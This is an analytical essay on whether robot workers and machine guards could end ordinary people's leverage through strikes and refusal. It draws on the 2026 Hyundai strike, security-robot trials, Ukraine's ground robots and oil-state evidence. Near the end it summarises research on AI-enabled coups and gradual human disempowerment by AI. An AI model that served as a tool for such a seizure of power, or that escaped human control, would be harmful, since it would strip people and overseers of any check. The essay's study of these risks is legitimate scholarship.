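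Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found in *Robots and Firms* (2021) that Spanish firms that bought robots raised output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years and employment by around 10 per cent, while labour's share of their costs fell. Some of the new jobs replaced jobs at competitors without robots, which shrank. Studying only the firms that adopted robots therefore makes automation look better for workers than it is. The American comparison of whole regions avoids this problem by counting both kinds of firm.

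*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), which estimated that further automation would raise the average American wage, is a more recent reason for optimism. None of this evidence suggests that robots have caused mass unemployment so far. But workers can lose collective strength even if jobs and wages don't fall, and the German results suggest how. If a country loses jobs in car plants and gains them in shops, offices and care homes, the number of jobs may stay the same while fewer of them are unionized.

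Agnolin, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig measured this shift in *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*. They compiled new figures for union membership by region and industry in fifteen western European countries between 2002 and 2018, and compared regions by their exposure to industrial robots. Membership fell more in regions with greater exposure, mainly because employment had moved from industries with many union members to industries with few. They found no clear sign that the workers who remained in the automating industries were leaving their unions.

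The workers who remain in a factory may be as well organised as before, and each may be harder to do without. But fewer people can take part in a strike that matters, and fewer voters and families have a direct interest in the outcome.

### What factory robots do now

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024. South Korea has the most per factory worker, roughly one for every ten. Most industrial robots are mechanical arms that weld, paint or lift in a fixed place. Car plants have long used them for bodywork, but people still do most of the final assembly, which involves feeding wires through gaps, fitting trim and coping with parts that are slightly out of position.

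Humanoid robots can bring machines into plants designed for people. *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind's announcement of 10 November 2026, presented a new model for controlling robots and described a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines. A humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96 per cent success. This is real factory work, though among the simpler jobs in the plant. At one pick a minute, the robot would still need help a little more than twice an hour, so the plant would need fewer people but would still need some.

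Hyundai Motor Group announced in May 2026 that it would deploy 25,000 Atlas humanoid robots, made by Boston Dynamics, an American company it controls. The first will go to its plant near Savannah, Georgia, from 2028. According to *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots* (Pearl, 2026), Atlas will begin by putting small parts in the right order for assembly, and by 2030 Hyundai wants it to handle heavy loads, repetitive motions and complex operations. The group has set no date for its Korean factories, but it has said it will extend the robots' use to other sites.

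### The Hyundai dispute of 2026

When Hyundai announced its plans for Atlas early in 2026, its Korean union, which has almost 40,000 members, said that it would refuse to have the robots on production lines without an agreement. The union then added a demand for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" to that year's wage talks, which opened on 6 May. Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* that the members wanted explicit assurances against job losses.

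Reports differ on how much control the union asked for. Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, wrote that it wanted a veto. Seol (2026), a Korean reporter who covered the talks in July, wrote that it asked the company to consult it before introducing AI or robots, and to guarantee jobs and conditions. The union also wanted monthly salaries instead of hourly pay, because automation would reduce the overtime and night work that its members' income depends on. Pearl suggested that the union's demand for retirement at 65 instead of 60 had a similar purpose, since a company can reduce its workforce by not replacing workers who retire.

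Most of the argument, however, was about money. The union asked for 149,600 won more a month in base pay and 30 per cent of the previous year's net profit as bonuses. Workers at the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix had just won record bonuses, which had raised expectations throughout Korean industry.

On 24 June, 34,371 members voted to strike. That was 92 per cent of the 37,348 who voted and 87 per cent of the 39,668 members, which explains why the press gave two figures. Yang (2026), a reporter for the Korean news site iNews24, gave 87 per cent. Stan gave 92 per cent but wrongly applied it to the whole membership. On 25 June a state mediation committee ended its work on the case, and the union gained the legal right to strike.

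The walkouts began on 13 July at two hours a shift and soon lengthened to four. On 21 August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. Each worker struck for 60 hours in all, and because the factories run two shifts, the production lines lost about 120 hours. Industry sources quoted in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) estimated the loss at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales.

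A second Korea Times article from the same day, Lee (2026), *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, put lost sales at only "more than 1 trillion won". The larger estimate is about 42 million won ($30,000) per missing vehicle, which is a plausible average price, while 1 trillion won is only 18 million per vehicle, which is too low. The smaller figure is probably a cautious minimum or an earlier count. Both figures overstate the lasting damage, because Hyundai can build some of the missing cars later.

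The two sides reached a deal on 25 August. Workers would get 100,000 won more a month, a bonus of 400 per cent of monthly base pay plus 12.7 million won, and fifteen Hyundai shares. According to The Korea Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Union Reach Tentative Wage Agreement After 111 Days* (2026), the union valued the package at 40.84 million won a member, or about $29,500. At the start of August the company had offered 89,000 won a month and a bonus of 350 per cent plus 10 million won, so the later strikes may have helped win another 11,000 won a month, half a month's base pay and 2.7 million won. Hyundai also dropped ten damages claims, worth 21.17 billion won, against the union over earlier disputes, which makes future strikes less risky for the union.

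The union won much less on robots. According to Hyundai's statement, both sides agreed that robotics and physical AI, meaning AI that acts through machines, were essential to the company's future. The company promised to share information on new projects openly and to work with the union in responding to changes in the industry. Reuters, which saw the text of the agreement, reported that the two sides would discuss employment when the company introduced new businesses (*Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes*, AsiaOne, 2026). The reported terms include neither a job guarantee nor a veto, so the union gets advance warning but Hyundai can go ahead after the discussion.

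The strikes may not even have won that much. The Korean business news service Edaily (2026) reported on 6 July, a week before the first walkout, that the two sides were close to a special accord on consultation over AI, electric-car plants, batteries and hydrogen. If so, weeks of stoppages changed the company's position on pay but hardly at all on robots. The other protections the union had asked for were postponed. The retirement age will rise only if Parliament changes the law, and monthly salaries were left to longer-term talks.

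The clearest promise about jobs was to hire 500 new production workers, 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028. Kwon and Hwang (2026), writing for the Korean site Newsway, read this as a trade in which the union accepted the factory's transformation in return for job security. But 500 is a small number for that purpose, about 1.3 per cent of the union's membership, and Hong (2026) noted that Hyundai will be moving large numbers of workers around anyway while it rebuilds parts of its Korean plants. *Hyundai autoworkers' union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), from the World Socialist Web Site, compares the 500 hires with nearly 10,000 jobs cut over the past decade. The site has a strong political interest in calling union leaders traitors, but its criticism that the job promises were weak does not depend on that.

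Members approved the deal on 31 August by 19,183 votes to 11,914, according to both the US edition of the Korean business daily Herald Business (2026) and the socialist site. Supporters made up 62 per cent of voters but only 48 per cent of all members, compared with the 87 per cent who had backed a strike in June. Members voted on the whole package, so it is unclear from the result whether the doubters objected to the pay, the robots or something else.

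The dispute is weak evidence about how much workers can win on automation, because the union made many other demands and members may have cared more about one of those. It is better evidence about when workers have leverage. The union could keep Hyundai from building 55,200 vehicles because no robot could build them instead. The company also raised pay despite the announcement of 25,000 humanoids, presumably because robots due in 2028 could not keep an assembly line running in August 2026.

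Hyundai can now improve its Atlas robots in Georgia, where the Korean union has no members and cannot call a strike. If the robots learn final assembly there and then come to Korea, a walkout in Korea will stop only the work the robots still can't do. The union therefore probably has the most leverage before then. Its next talks with Hyundai are in 2027, a year before the first Atlas is due to start work in Georgia, and the two sides have already agreed to discuss bonuses again.

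## Replacing guards and soldiers with machines

The Hyundai workers had leverage because no robot could yet do their jobs. Whether guards have the same leverage depends on whether a robot can do theirs. A guard keeps watch, deters people by being seen, uses force when deterrence fails, and decides when force is called for.

A rifle fires only if the person holding it pulls the trigger, so armed force has always depended on the decisions of the people carrying the weapons. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers who had shot into the crowds one day refused to do it again the next morning. A person still makes that decision when a camera takes over a guard's watch, but not when a machine picks its own targets.

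### Watching

Buildings have had security cameras for decades, but people had to watch the footage. Facial recognition software now analyzes most of it and can identify individual people in a crowd.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether facial-recognition AI helps a government keep order. They compared records of unrest across China with government purchasing contracts. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*, the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million contracts from 2013 to 2019. After unrest in an area, the local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI, and the extra purchases reduced later unrest. SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a Stanford summary of the working paper, notes that these purchases also stimulated innovation in both government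 and commercial products. A government that buys AI to control unrest can therefore speed up the development of surveillance technology.

The records of unrest may be unreliable because they come from a database of news reports. If officials who buy more cameras also get better at keeping protests out of the news, part of the measured fall in unrest is only a fall in reporting. China's newer rules on facial recognition are unlikely to change much, because security forces will not need permission to identify people, as Laursen writes in *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*.

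Police still have to act on the names that cameras give them, but they can do it later and with fewer people. Suppose 10,000 people march through a city. Stopping them might take thousands of police that evening. If cameras have identified the marchers, a hundred officers working in pairs, with each pair visiting ten homes a day, can visit them all in twenty days. The officers also meet the marchers one at a time. A crowd can sometimes persuade soldiers to turn back, as residents of Beijing did at first in 1989, but it is much harder for one frightened person to persuade officers at the door.

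### Deterring

A guard at a door has an effect only if people believe that she, or someone she calls, will act. Several American companies have tried to get the same effect from robots with cameras. Proof News, a nonprofit news outlet, found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. It published the count with the technology site 404 Media in *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* (August 2026). The Silicon Valley company Knightscope had won the most contracts and had most of the cancellations.

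The city of Dublin, Ohio, began a two-year trial of a Knightscope robot called DubBot in a downtown park but ended it after less than ten months. The robot had identified no crimes and led to no tickets or arrests, and a city spokeswoman said that it "did not fully meet our operational needs". This does not prove that DubBot failed, because a perfect deterrent would also lead to no arrests, but the city had little evidence that it had worked.

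San Antonio's airport gave up on its Knightscope robot after a month. The robot had trouble scanning badges and finding its way around, and it responded poorly to a door alarm. Price can't have been the main obstacle, because the lease would have cost $21,000 a year. Keeping one human guard at a post day and night takes about 4.2 full-time people, or about $168,000 a year at the average pay of $40,000 each.

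Thirteen endings out of 21 is not a reliable failure rate, because Proof News relied on news stories and on customers who chose to reply, and a city's trial in a public park is easier to find than a contract at a private warehouse. Two of the sceptics it quoted also run companies that supply human guards.

In the largest recent contract, signed in October 2026, Asylon Robotics agreed to supply the security company Securitas with 26 systems, including flying drones and robot dogs, for $17 million over five years, according to Koetsier (2026), in *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever*. The systems will guard an American infrastructure operator. At about $131,000 a year, however, each one costs six times as much as the San Antonio lease and not much less than paying people to staff a post around the clock. Asylon is targeting sites such as ports and military bases,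 which have very long fences over rough ground and where most of the work is watching. People at the site and at remote screens will work alongside the machines.

Knightscope, which makes security robots, has also moved toward combining them with human guards. It bought Event Risk, a company that supplies guards, and its executives discussed combining robots with traditional guarding on a call with analysts in November, as Bosch (2026) reported in *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges*. The purchase probably means Knightscope has found work its robots can't do, including dealing with people. The owner of a guard company near Dublin told Proof News that a robot can't calm down a tense situation.

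### Using force

Private guards seldom use force, so we can learn little about robots' use of force from the machines that replace them. War is a better test, and Ukraine has used far more ground robots than Russia has.

FPV drones, small explosive drones that pilots steer by video link, have made driving near the front extremely dangerous, so Ukraine sends wheeled and tracked robots to bring in supplies and carry out the wounded. The Ministry of Defence counts their missions. The figures up to August come from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, those for October from Farrell's (2026) *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, and those for November from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*.

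| Month in 2026 | Robot missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| April | 11,028 |
| July | 19,940 |
| August | 25,143 |
| October | 31,398 |
| November | 31,769 |

In October the robots completed a mission about every 85 seconds. The monthly number of missions rose by 26 per cent in August but by only 1 per cent in November. November is a day shorter than October, and one slow month is not enough to show that growth has levelled off.

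Very little of this is fighting. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that combat makes up 2 per cent of the robots' tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion dedicated to ground robots. In September, UNITED24 Media put the total number of robot assaults up to then only in the dozens.

Armed robots have been better at holding positions than at attacking. According to Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, a robot with a machine gun reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025 with no soldiers beside it, though it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) treats the capture of a position by robots that spring as a milestone, but points out that infantry can climb, jump or wade past obstacles that stop a machine on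 wheels or tracks.

In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported the largest robot attack so far, near Lyman in eastern Ukraine. Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists 28 machines. Two carried automatic grenade launchers, eighteen carried a pair of anti-tank weapons each, and eight were rolling bombs. No Ukrainian infantry took part, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal. A Ukrainian brigade had already carried out a smaller assault using only robots in late 2024, so 24 Kanal was wrong to call this one the first.

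The Russians said they stopped the robots with FPV drones and bombs dropped from the air. They had an obvious reason to say so, but Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, also judged that the Russian drones had won. Axe thought a later attack might get through because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

Ukraine turned to machines partly because it had run short of people willing to fight. In January its defence minister said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and about 2 million men were avoiding mobilisation (Livingstone 2026, *'We don't have infantry'*). Most of these men were presumably trying to stay alive rather than to bargain. But their absence would once have left a government with little choice except to offer better terms or punish more harshly, whereas Ukraine could also send machines.

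It is harder to say how many soldiers the machines have replaced. The commander of a robot unit in the Third Army Corps told 24 Kanal that robots had replaced about 6,000 infantrymen during an operation that autumn. He may be biased in favor of his robots, and 24 Kanal does not explain how he arrived at the number. Infantry still had to clear buildings and hold the ground.

### Deciding when to shoot

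People still make most of the decisions to fire. Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026) describes turrets that detect movement or body heat, follow the target and alert an operator, who decides whether to shoot. The operator is there to avoid hitting Ukrainian troops. This practical reason for keeping a person involved will weaken as the software gets better at telling friendly soldiers from enemy ones.

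The division of labour between operator and machine is also not always clear. The operator of one grenade-launcher turret can mark the edges of a wood, and if infantry move there, the turret will fire across the area in a zigzag by itself. A person has still made a decision, but it applies to an area and everyone in it. The head of Ark Robotics, quoted by Bidochko, estimates that no more than 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. That figure depends on what counts as truly autonomous, and a turret like this one is a borderline case.

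Distance may change what people are willing to do, even when a person still decides when to fire. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes an operator on the Kupiansk front, whom it calls Sid, who works in a cramped room and watches a grainy picture of a road several kilometres away. If an operator like him faced a crowd of civilians, shooting might be easier because nobody in the crowd could talk to him and he would not have to look at anyone he shot. But he would also be in no danger, so he would have less reason to fire in panic. Ukraine's experience can't show which effect is larger, because its operators are fighting an invading army.

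### The people behind the robots

A remote-controlled robot lets a soldier work from a shelter instead of a trench, but someone still has to drive the robot. RAND therefore doubts that ground robots greatly reduce the number of people an army needs. Bidochko notes that each extra drone generally needs another operator. Dug-in turrets need fewer operators, because one person in a shelter can use them to cover three or four sectors.

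The main gain so far is in lives saved, but the best-known figure is shaky. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* and Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* both report that Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30 per cent. Bidochko traces the figure to a 2024 General Staff model, which estimated the reduction that systematic use of robots could achieve.

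The machines need repairers as well as operators. Ukrainian brigades have workshops of ten to twelve people inside their drone battalions to repair machines, make parts and change radio frequencies when the Russians find a way to jam them. When a robot gets stuck in the mud, soldiers may have to walk several kilometres under drone attack to retrieve it. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology agency, told TWZ that about 99 per cent of the drones in use are made in Ukraine (*Inside the Effort to Build Ukraine's Ground Robot Arsenal*, 2026), but Euromaidan Press found units worried about parts from China. Most robots that travel far also need Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX.

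All these people and companies could refuse, but some have more leverage than others. Operators are easy to replace. Sid, who was 54 and had been in the army for six months, learned the work in a few days. Good repairers are scarcer, since they may have to know a dozen different machines.

A supplier can have more leverage than a guard or a soldier. In 2022 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, turned down an urgent request to extend Starlink's coverage to Sevastopol, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet with naval drones. Musk could withhold the coverage on his own, and no army could have replaced him in time. But he was also one of the richest people in the world. When the powerful depend less on soldiers, the people they depend on instead are not necessarily people whom the public can count on.

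Refusal also has to take effect before the ruler can find replacements, as it did in Petrograd but not in Beijing. Operators can stop a robot force at once, and so can whoever runs its satellite link, unless the robots can switch to radio or cable. Power workers could stop the batteries from charging within a day or so, unless the owner had generators.

If repairers refused to work, the effect would take longer to appear. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing two to five robots a day, so a fleet of 100 without repairs or replacements would last between three and seven weeks. It would last much longer against people who can't shoot back. If a chip maker stopped deliveries, the effect might not be felt for years. A ruler with a warehouse full of robots could hold out in the meantime, much as the British government used its coal stocks to hold out against the miners' strike that began in 1984.

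### How few people would be enough

Suppose an owner wants 1,000 guard posts staffed day and night. At 4.2 people per post, that takes 4,200 human guards. Suppose also that with a robot at each post instead, 120 repairers can look after all the robots. These numbers are invented, though the middle row of the table matches what Ukrainian operators can do with dug-in turrets.

| Robots per operator | Operators | Repairers | Total |
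|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,200 | 120 | 4,320 |
| 4 | 1,050 | 120 | 1,170 |
| 100 | 42 | 120 | 162 |

With one operator per robot, the owner needs slightly more people than before. The number falls when software lets one person supervise many machines. In the last row, only ten operators are on duty at any moment, and most of the people the owner still needs are repairers.

Each of the 162 technicians has far more leverage than any of the 4,200 guards did, and 162 people can agree on a strike more easily. But an owner can also choose 162 people carefully and pay them very well. At the earlier prices of 120 for a guard's loyalty and 1,920 for a technician's, the guards cost 504,000 and the technicians about 311,000. The owner could also divide the work so that no technician can control the robots alone, which would lower the price of their loyalty further.

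AI could take over the operators' work first, because that work consists of watching screens and sending commands. Bidochko writes that Ukrainian developers are now working on robots that navigate without GPS, switch between communication channels by themselves, and carry on or return home when they lose contact. Each of these functions lets a crew run more robots, and none requires a machine to choose whom to shoot.

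Repair is harder to turn over to machines because it takes manual work as well as knowledge. An armed robot with a jammed round cannot fire until a person clears it, though some robots can now be reloaded remotely. Vibration loosens bolts and damages electronics, so crews check the whole machine after every mission.

A Ukrainian ground robot costs $10,000 to $30,000, according to Small Wars Journal, so an owner could avoid much of the repair work by replacing broken robots. But if the workers who build the replacements can strike, the owner still depends on people who can refuse. An owner who wants to end that dependence therefore has to automate the robot factory and its parts suppliers too.

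### Cheap drones in the hands of the weak

A common reply is that cheap machines also arm the weak, and Ukraine is good evidence for this. With almost no navy, it used naval drones to sink or damage more than a dozen Russian warships and drive the rest of the Black Sea Fleet out of Crimea, according to the Atlantic Council. If the Russian account of the Lyman attack is right, small flying drones also stopped 28 armed ground robots, which usually cost far more apiece than such drones. People resisting a ruler's robot guards could use cheap drones in the same way.

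But Ukraine is weak only compared with Russia. It has a government that can tax and borrow, more than 200 makers of ground robots, foreign allies and a satellite network. People who oppose their own government usually have none of these. They would have to buy parts, meet and practise where the police can identify them, which facial recognition makes easier. The government can jam their radio links. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable avoid jamming, but their range is limited. A few determined people could probably still do a lot of damage, but they could not hold a city for long or run its water supply.

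Being able to do damage helps in a bargain. In the wage example where a robot costs 50 a day, if workers who lost their jobs could do damage worth 20 a day, the employer's fallback would drop from 50 to 30, and the wage would rise from 45 to 55.

The ability to do damage gives workers a worse kind of leverage than being needed, because an employer who only fears a worker gains by having him arrested and loses no work he needs. In the example, the employer keeps 45 a day by paying the higher wage, and would keep 55 if the workers could do no damage. Robot guards that prevented the damage for less than 10 a day per worker would therefore be cheaper than the raise.

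## The argument that automating both ends people's leverage

An employer who fears a strike can buy robots to do the work, and a ruler who fears a mutiny can buy armed robots. Ordinary people's remaining bargaining power depends on which of these kinds of robots the powerful have bought.

| | Human guards | Machine guards |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers | Workers can strike, and guards can refuse to break the strike | Workers can strike, but machines can force them back to work |
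| Machine workers | Nobody can strike, but guards can refuse to protect the income | Nobody can do either |

Nearly every society so far has had people as both workers and guards. A ruler with machine workers and human guards would be in much the same position as one who lives on oil revenue. The money comes in without most people's labour, but the ruler still needs soldiers and police to protect it, and has to keep at least those people content.

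Machine guards over human workers could be worse for the workers. In the earlier wage example, an employer who could punish people for leaving kept 90 a day from each worker instead of 30, before paying for guards. If machine guards cost only 10 a day per worker, the employer keeps 80, and would prefer a robot worker only if it cost less than 20 a day. Very cheap robot workers would therefore remove the employer's motive for forced labour, but also the employer's reason to keep the workers fed.

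Only joint automation removes both kinds of refusal, and it does so completely only when the machines no longer need human repairers and suppliers.

### Who has made the argument

The American writer Peter Frase combined the two halves of the argument in *Four Futures*, a 2011 essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin. Frase assumed that machines could do all the work and described four societies, which differ in whether resources are plentiful and whether people are equal. In the unequal society with plentiful resources, which he called "rentism", owners would live on licence fees for the designs that the machines use. He called the unequal society with scarce resources "exterminism", a term he took from the historian E. P. Thompson.

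Frase reasoned that workers and capitalists had been enemies who needed each other, and that robots would end that need while leaving them enemies. In his account, the rich could buy off the poor, though payments might encourage larger demands, or hide behind walls, though the walls might fail. The remaining option was to kill the poor. Szetela quotes Frase's later book, which describes the poor in such a world as "merely a danger and an inconvenience".

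Exterminism is not quite joint automation, because Frase expected a lucky few people to keep jobs as guards alongside the drones. It also doesn't fully explain why the rich would kill the poor. Machine guards that could kill the poor could probably also keep them out, so the poor would no longer be much of a danger. Scarcity would still give the rich a motive, but only if they wanted the land and energy that other people use.

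The economics writer Noah Smith made the case about guards separately in 2013. He argued that guns had let barely trained peasants defeat knights, so the age of the gun was also an age of "People Power", as First Things' *The New Gunpowder* (2014) summarised it. He predicted that autonomous drones could end that age by becoming cheaper than infantry. In Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), Smith called the prediction "utterly vindicated". Drones now dominate the front in Ukraine, but Smith also noted that people still pilot them, and a pilot can refuse orders just as a rifleman can.

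In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) suggested that industrialisation may have helped democracy spread and that automation could reverse this by making labour less valuable. Three longer works followed in early 2025, and they differ on who would end up with power.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think that no human being might end up in control. People steer society openly when they vote, boycott or choose what to buy. They also steer it without trying, because economies, governments and cultures need human work and thought to function. Firms and states that keep people in charge will lose to rivals that hand decisions to AI, so people could lose their influence without anyone planning it. The owners of the machines could lose control too.

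In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect states and companies to neglect people because people will no longer bring in money or threaten anyone's hold on power. These organisations need not wish anybody harm to stop paying for schools and salaries that bring them no return.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes how a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company could seize a country using AI systems loyal to one person. Strikes against the new regime might fail because machines could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could then replace even the people who had helped with the coup. So anyone a plotter asks for help has a selfish reason to refuse, at least while the plotter still needs helpers.

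These routes could also combine. A country might automate its army because it feared a rival, with no thought of a coup, and then elect a president who realized that the automated army made one possible.

The argument common to these works has five premises:

1. The powerful make concessions largely because they need people.
2. What they need from people is mainly work and guarding.
3. Machines can supply both.
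4. The machines will obey their owners.
5. Nothing else would protect people.

If all five are true, people lose their bargaining power and then whatever they had won with it. The first loss doesn't always lead to the second, since a small child has almost no bargaining power and may still live very well.

### Do the powerful give way because they need people?

Past strikes and mutinies mostly fit the idea that the powerful make concessions when they need people, though other causes usually contributed too. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed the research on why elites accepted democracy and found three practical reasons: wars required mass armies, industry required educated workers, and growing equality made democracy less frightening to the rich.

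Equality differs from the other two reasons because it doesn't depend on elites needing anybody. When the gap between rich and poor narrows, poor voters have less to gain from heavy taxes, and owners who can move their capital abroad have less to fear from those voters. On this account, elites gave way because they had less to lose. Robots could make generosity even easier for the rich by raising output, but they could also widen the gap between owners and everyone else, which would make the rich more afraid of voters.

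Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt did much to spread democracy, because countries where more people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, and they still needed NATO's aircraft to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. But private gun ownership is a poor measure of how much a ruler fears revolt, because rulers can also fall when their own soldiers stop obeying them, as Nicholas II did. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites better evidence, a study by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen which found that European countries between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when the threat of revolution was higher.

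*Crisis without Collapse* also contains a formal model, in which the elite gives the poor just enough that revolt isn't worth the risk. As an invented example, suppose a poor person has 10 a year and would have 40 after a successful revolt and nothing after a failed one. If a revolt has an even chance of success, it is worth 20, so the elite hands over 10. If machine guards cut the chance to one in four, a revolt is worth only 10 and the elite hands over nothing, even if the guards are never used. As in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, this reasoning doesn't apply to concessions that have become institutions, such as the vote or a constitutional right to support.

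Drago and Laine also give the moral ideas of the Enlightenment and growing wealth as reasons why states came to treat people better. It is therefore safest to claim only that states' need for people explains a large part of what people have won, without specifying how much.

### Taxpayers, customers, admirers and allies

Rulers also need taxes, most of which now come from people. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the European Union's public finances using 2023 data. Because governments there tax labour more heavily than capital, deficits grow when automation shifts income from wages to profits, even though output and wages both rise in the baseline model.

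Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of national income and profits the rest, with a tax of 40 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on profits. The state collects 24 + 8 = 32 per cent of national income. If the wage share falls to 40 per cent, it collects 16 + 12 = 28 per cent, and must raise the tax on profits to about 27 per cent to make up the difference. The state can replace the money, but it then depends more on the owners of machines and less on workers, because it needed taxpayers mostly for their work. Drago and Laine suggest watching for this shift in government accounts. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

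Firms also need customers. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the American economy, so owners may seem likely to ruin themselves if they let people grow poor. Frase saw the same problem in rentism, where owners live on licence fees and need people who can pay them. A basic income could solve it, but each owner would prefer the others to fund it.

Owners need customers less than it seems, because customers without wages would be spending money taxed from the owners. Suppose owners pay 100 in tax, and people spend all of it on goods that cost the owners 60 to make. The owners get their 100 back but are 60 worse off, because they paid to make the goods. They could have used the same machines to make things for themselves or for one another. Drago and Laine suggest that owners might instead want to colonise Mars or control territory, for example.

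Some owners would still want servants or an audience, because having people at their command is a mark of status. Frase expected this, and no machine can fully replace a servant if the point is to be served by a human. But in Emerson's terms, dependence also falls when what someone wants is easy to get elsewhere. With billions of people looking for an income, owners could easily replace any one servant, so no single servant could ask for much.

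Rulers also want the public to believe in their right to rule. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reviews research finding that autocrats stay in power by combining repression with rewards for their supporters and efforts to win approval. Hume thought rulers needed approval because they needed people to obey them, and a ruler whose robots fire on command needs it much less. Approval may also become easier to win. In the model of *Polarization by Design* (2025), an elite that needs majority support uses cheap AI persuasion to keep the public divided. When two elites compete, the outcome is less certain, and competition can even make the public less divided.

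Rivalry between owners is a more serious objection to the argument, since a weaker owner may want ordinary people as allies. Parties in nineteenth-century parliaments sometimes gave people the vote to gain an advantage over their opponents, and rival owners of machines might do something similar as long as elections still mattered. If they fought with armies of robots instead, ordinary people could do little to help either side.

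Competition might even make the powerful less generous. Drago and Laine draw on *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), in which McInnes and colleagues argue that states can keep only the social arrangements that let them compete. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favoured small elites in chariots. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies of infantry, and inequality fell. By the same logic, a state that spent its machines' output on its people could lose to one that spent it on more machines. The handicap might be small, though, because if output grew tenfold, keeping everybody at today's income would take only a tenth of it.

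### Evidence from oil states

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when rulers' income does not come from most people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. The more a country relied on oil exports, the less democratic it tended to be, even when he allowed for income and other differences. He found at least some support for three explanations: oil money let governments tax people less and spend more on favours, it helped pay for soldiers, and growth based on oil did less than other growth to move people into the industrial and service jobs that tend to make them press for democracy.

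Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparing countries can make old differences between them look like effects of oil. Saudi Arabia, for instance, was not a democracy before it had oil. They followed each country over time, using data back to the nineteenth century, and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they grew more reliant on resources. Some of their results even suggested that resources helped democracy.

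In 2014 Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hold democracy back, but only from about 1980. During the 1970s many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies, so the profits began to go to rulers. If Andersen and Ross are right, an income that doesn't depend on the population is dangerous mainly when the ruler controls it. Machines owned by many competing firms would then threaten democracy less than machines owned by the state or by a company closely tied to it.

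Norway is the standard example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Drago and Laine value its oil fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. But Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service long before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

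That is encouraging for countries that are democracies when the robots arrive, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. Oil brings in only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, so the government still depends mostly on the work and spending of its people. It also relies on Norwegians to staff the police and army.

Autocracies with oil also differ greatly from one another. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same analogy between oil and AI but names Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is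 very hard to reconcile with these numbers.

Eibl and Hertog think threats of revolt explain why some oil-rich autocrats are generous. Oman's sultan, for example, faced a long rebellion in the province of Dhofar, which ended in the mid-1970s. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who concedes out of fear can return to repression later, and that surveillance and armed drones would make revolts easier to stop. The first reply does not fit Oman well, where public services kept improving for decades after the rebellion. The second is more convincing, but it depends on machines replacing human guards, which has not yet happened in any oil state.

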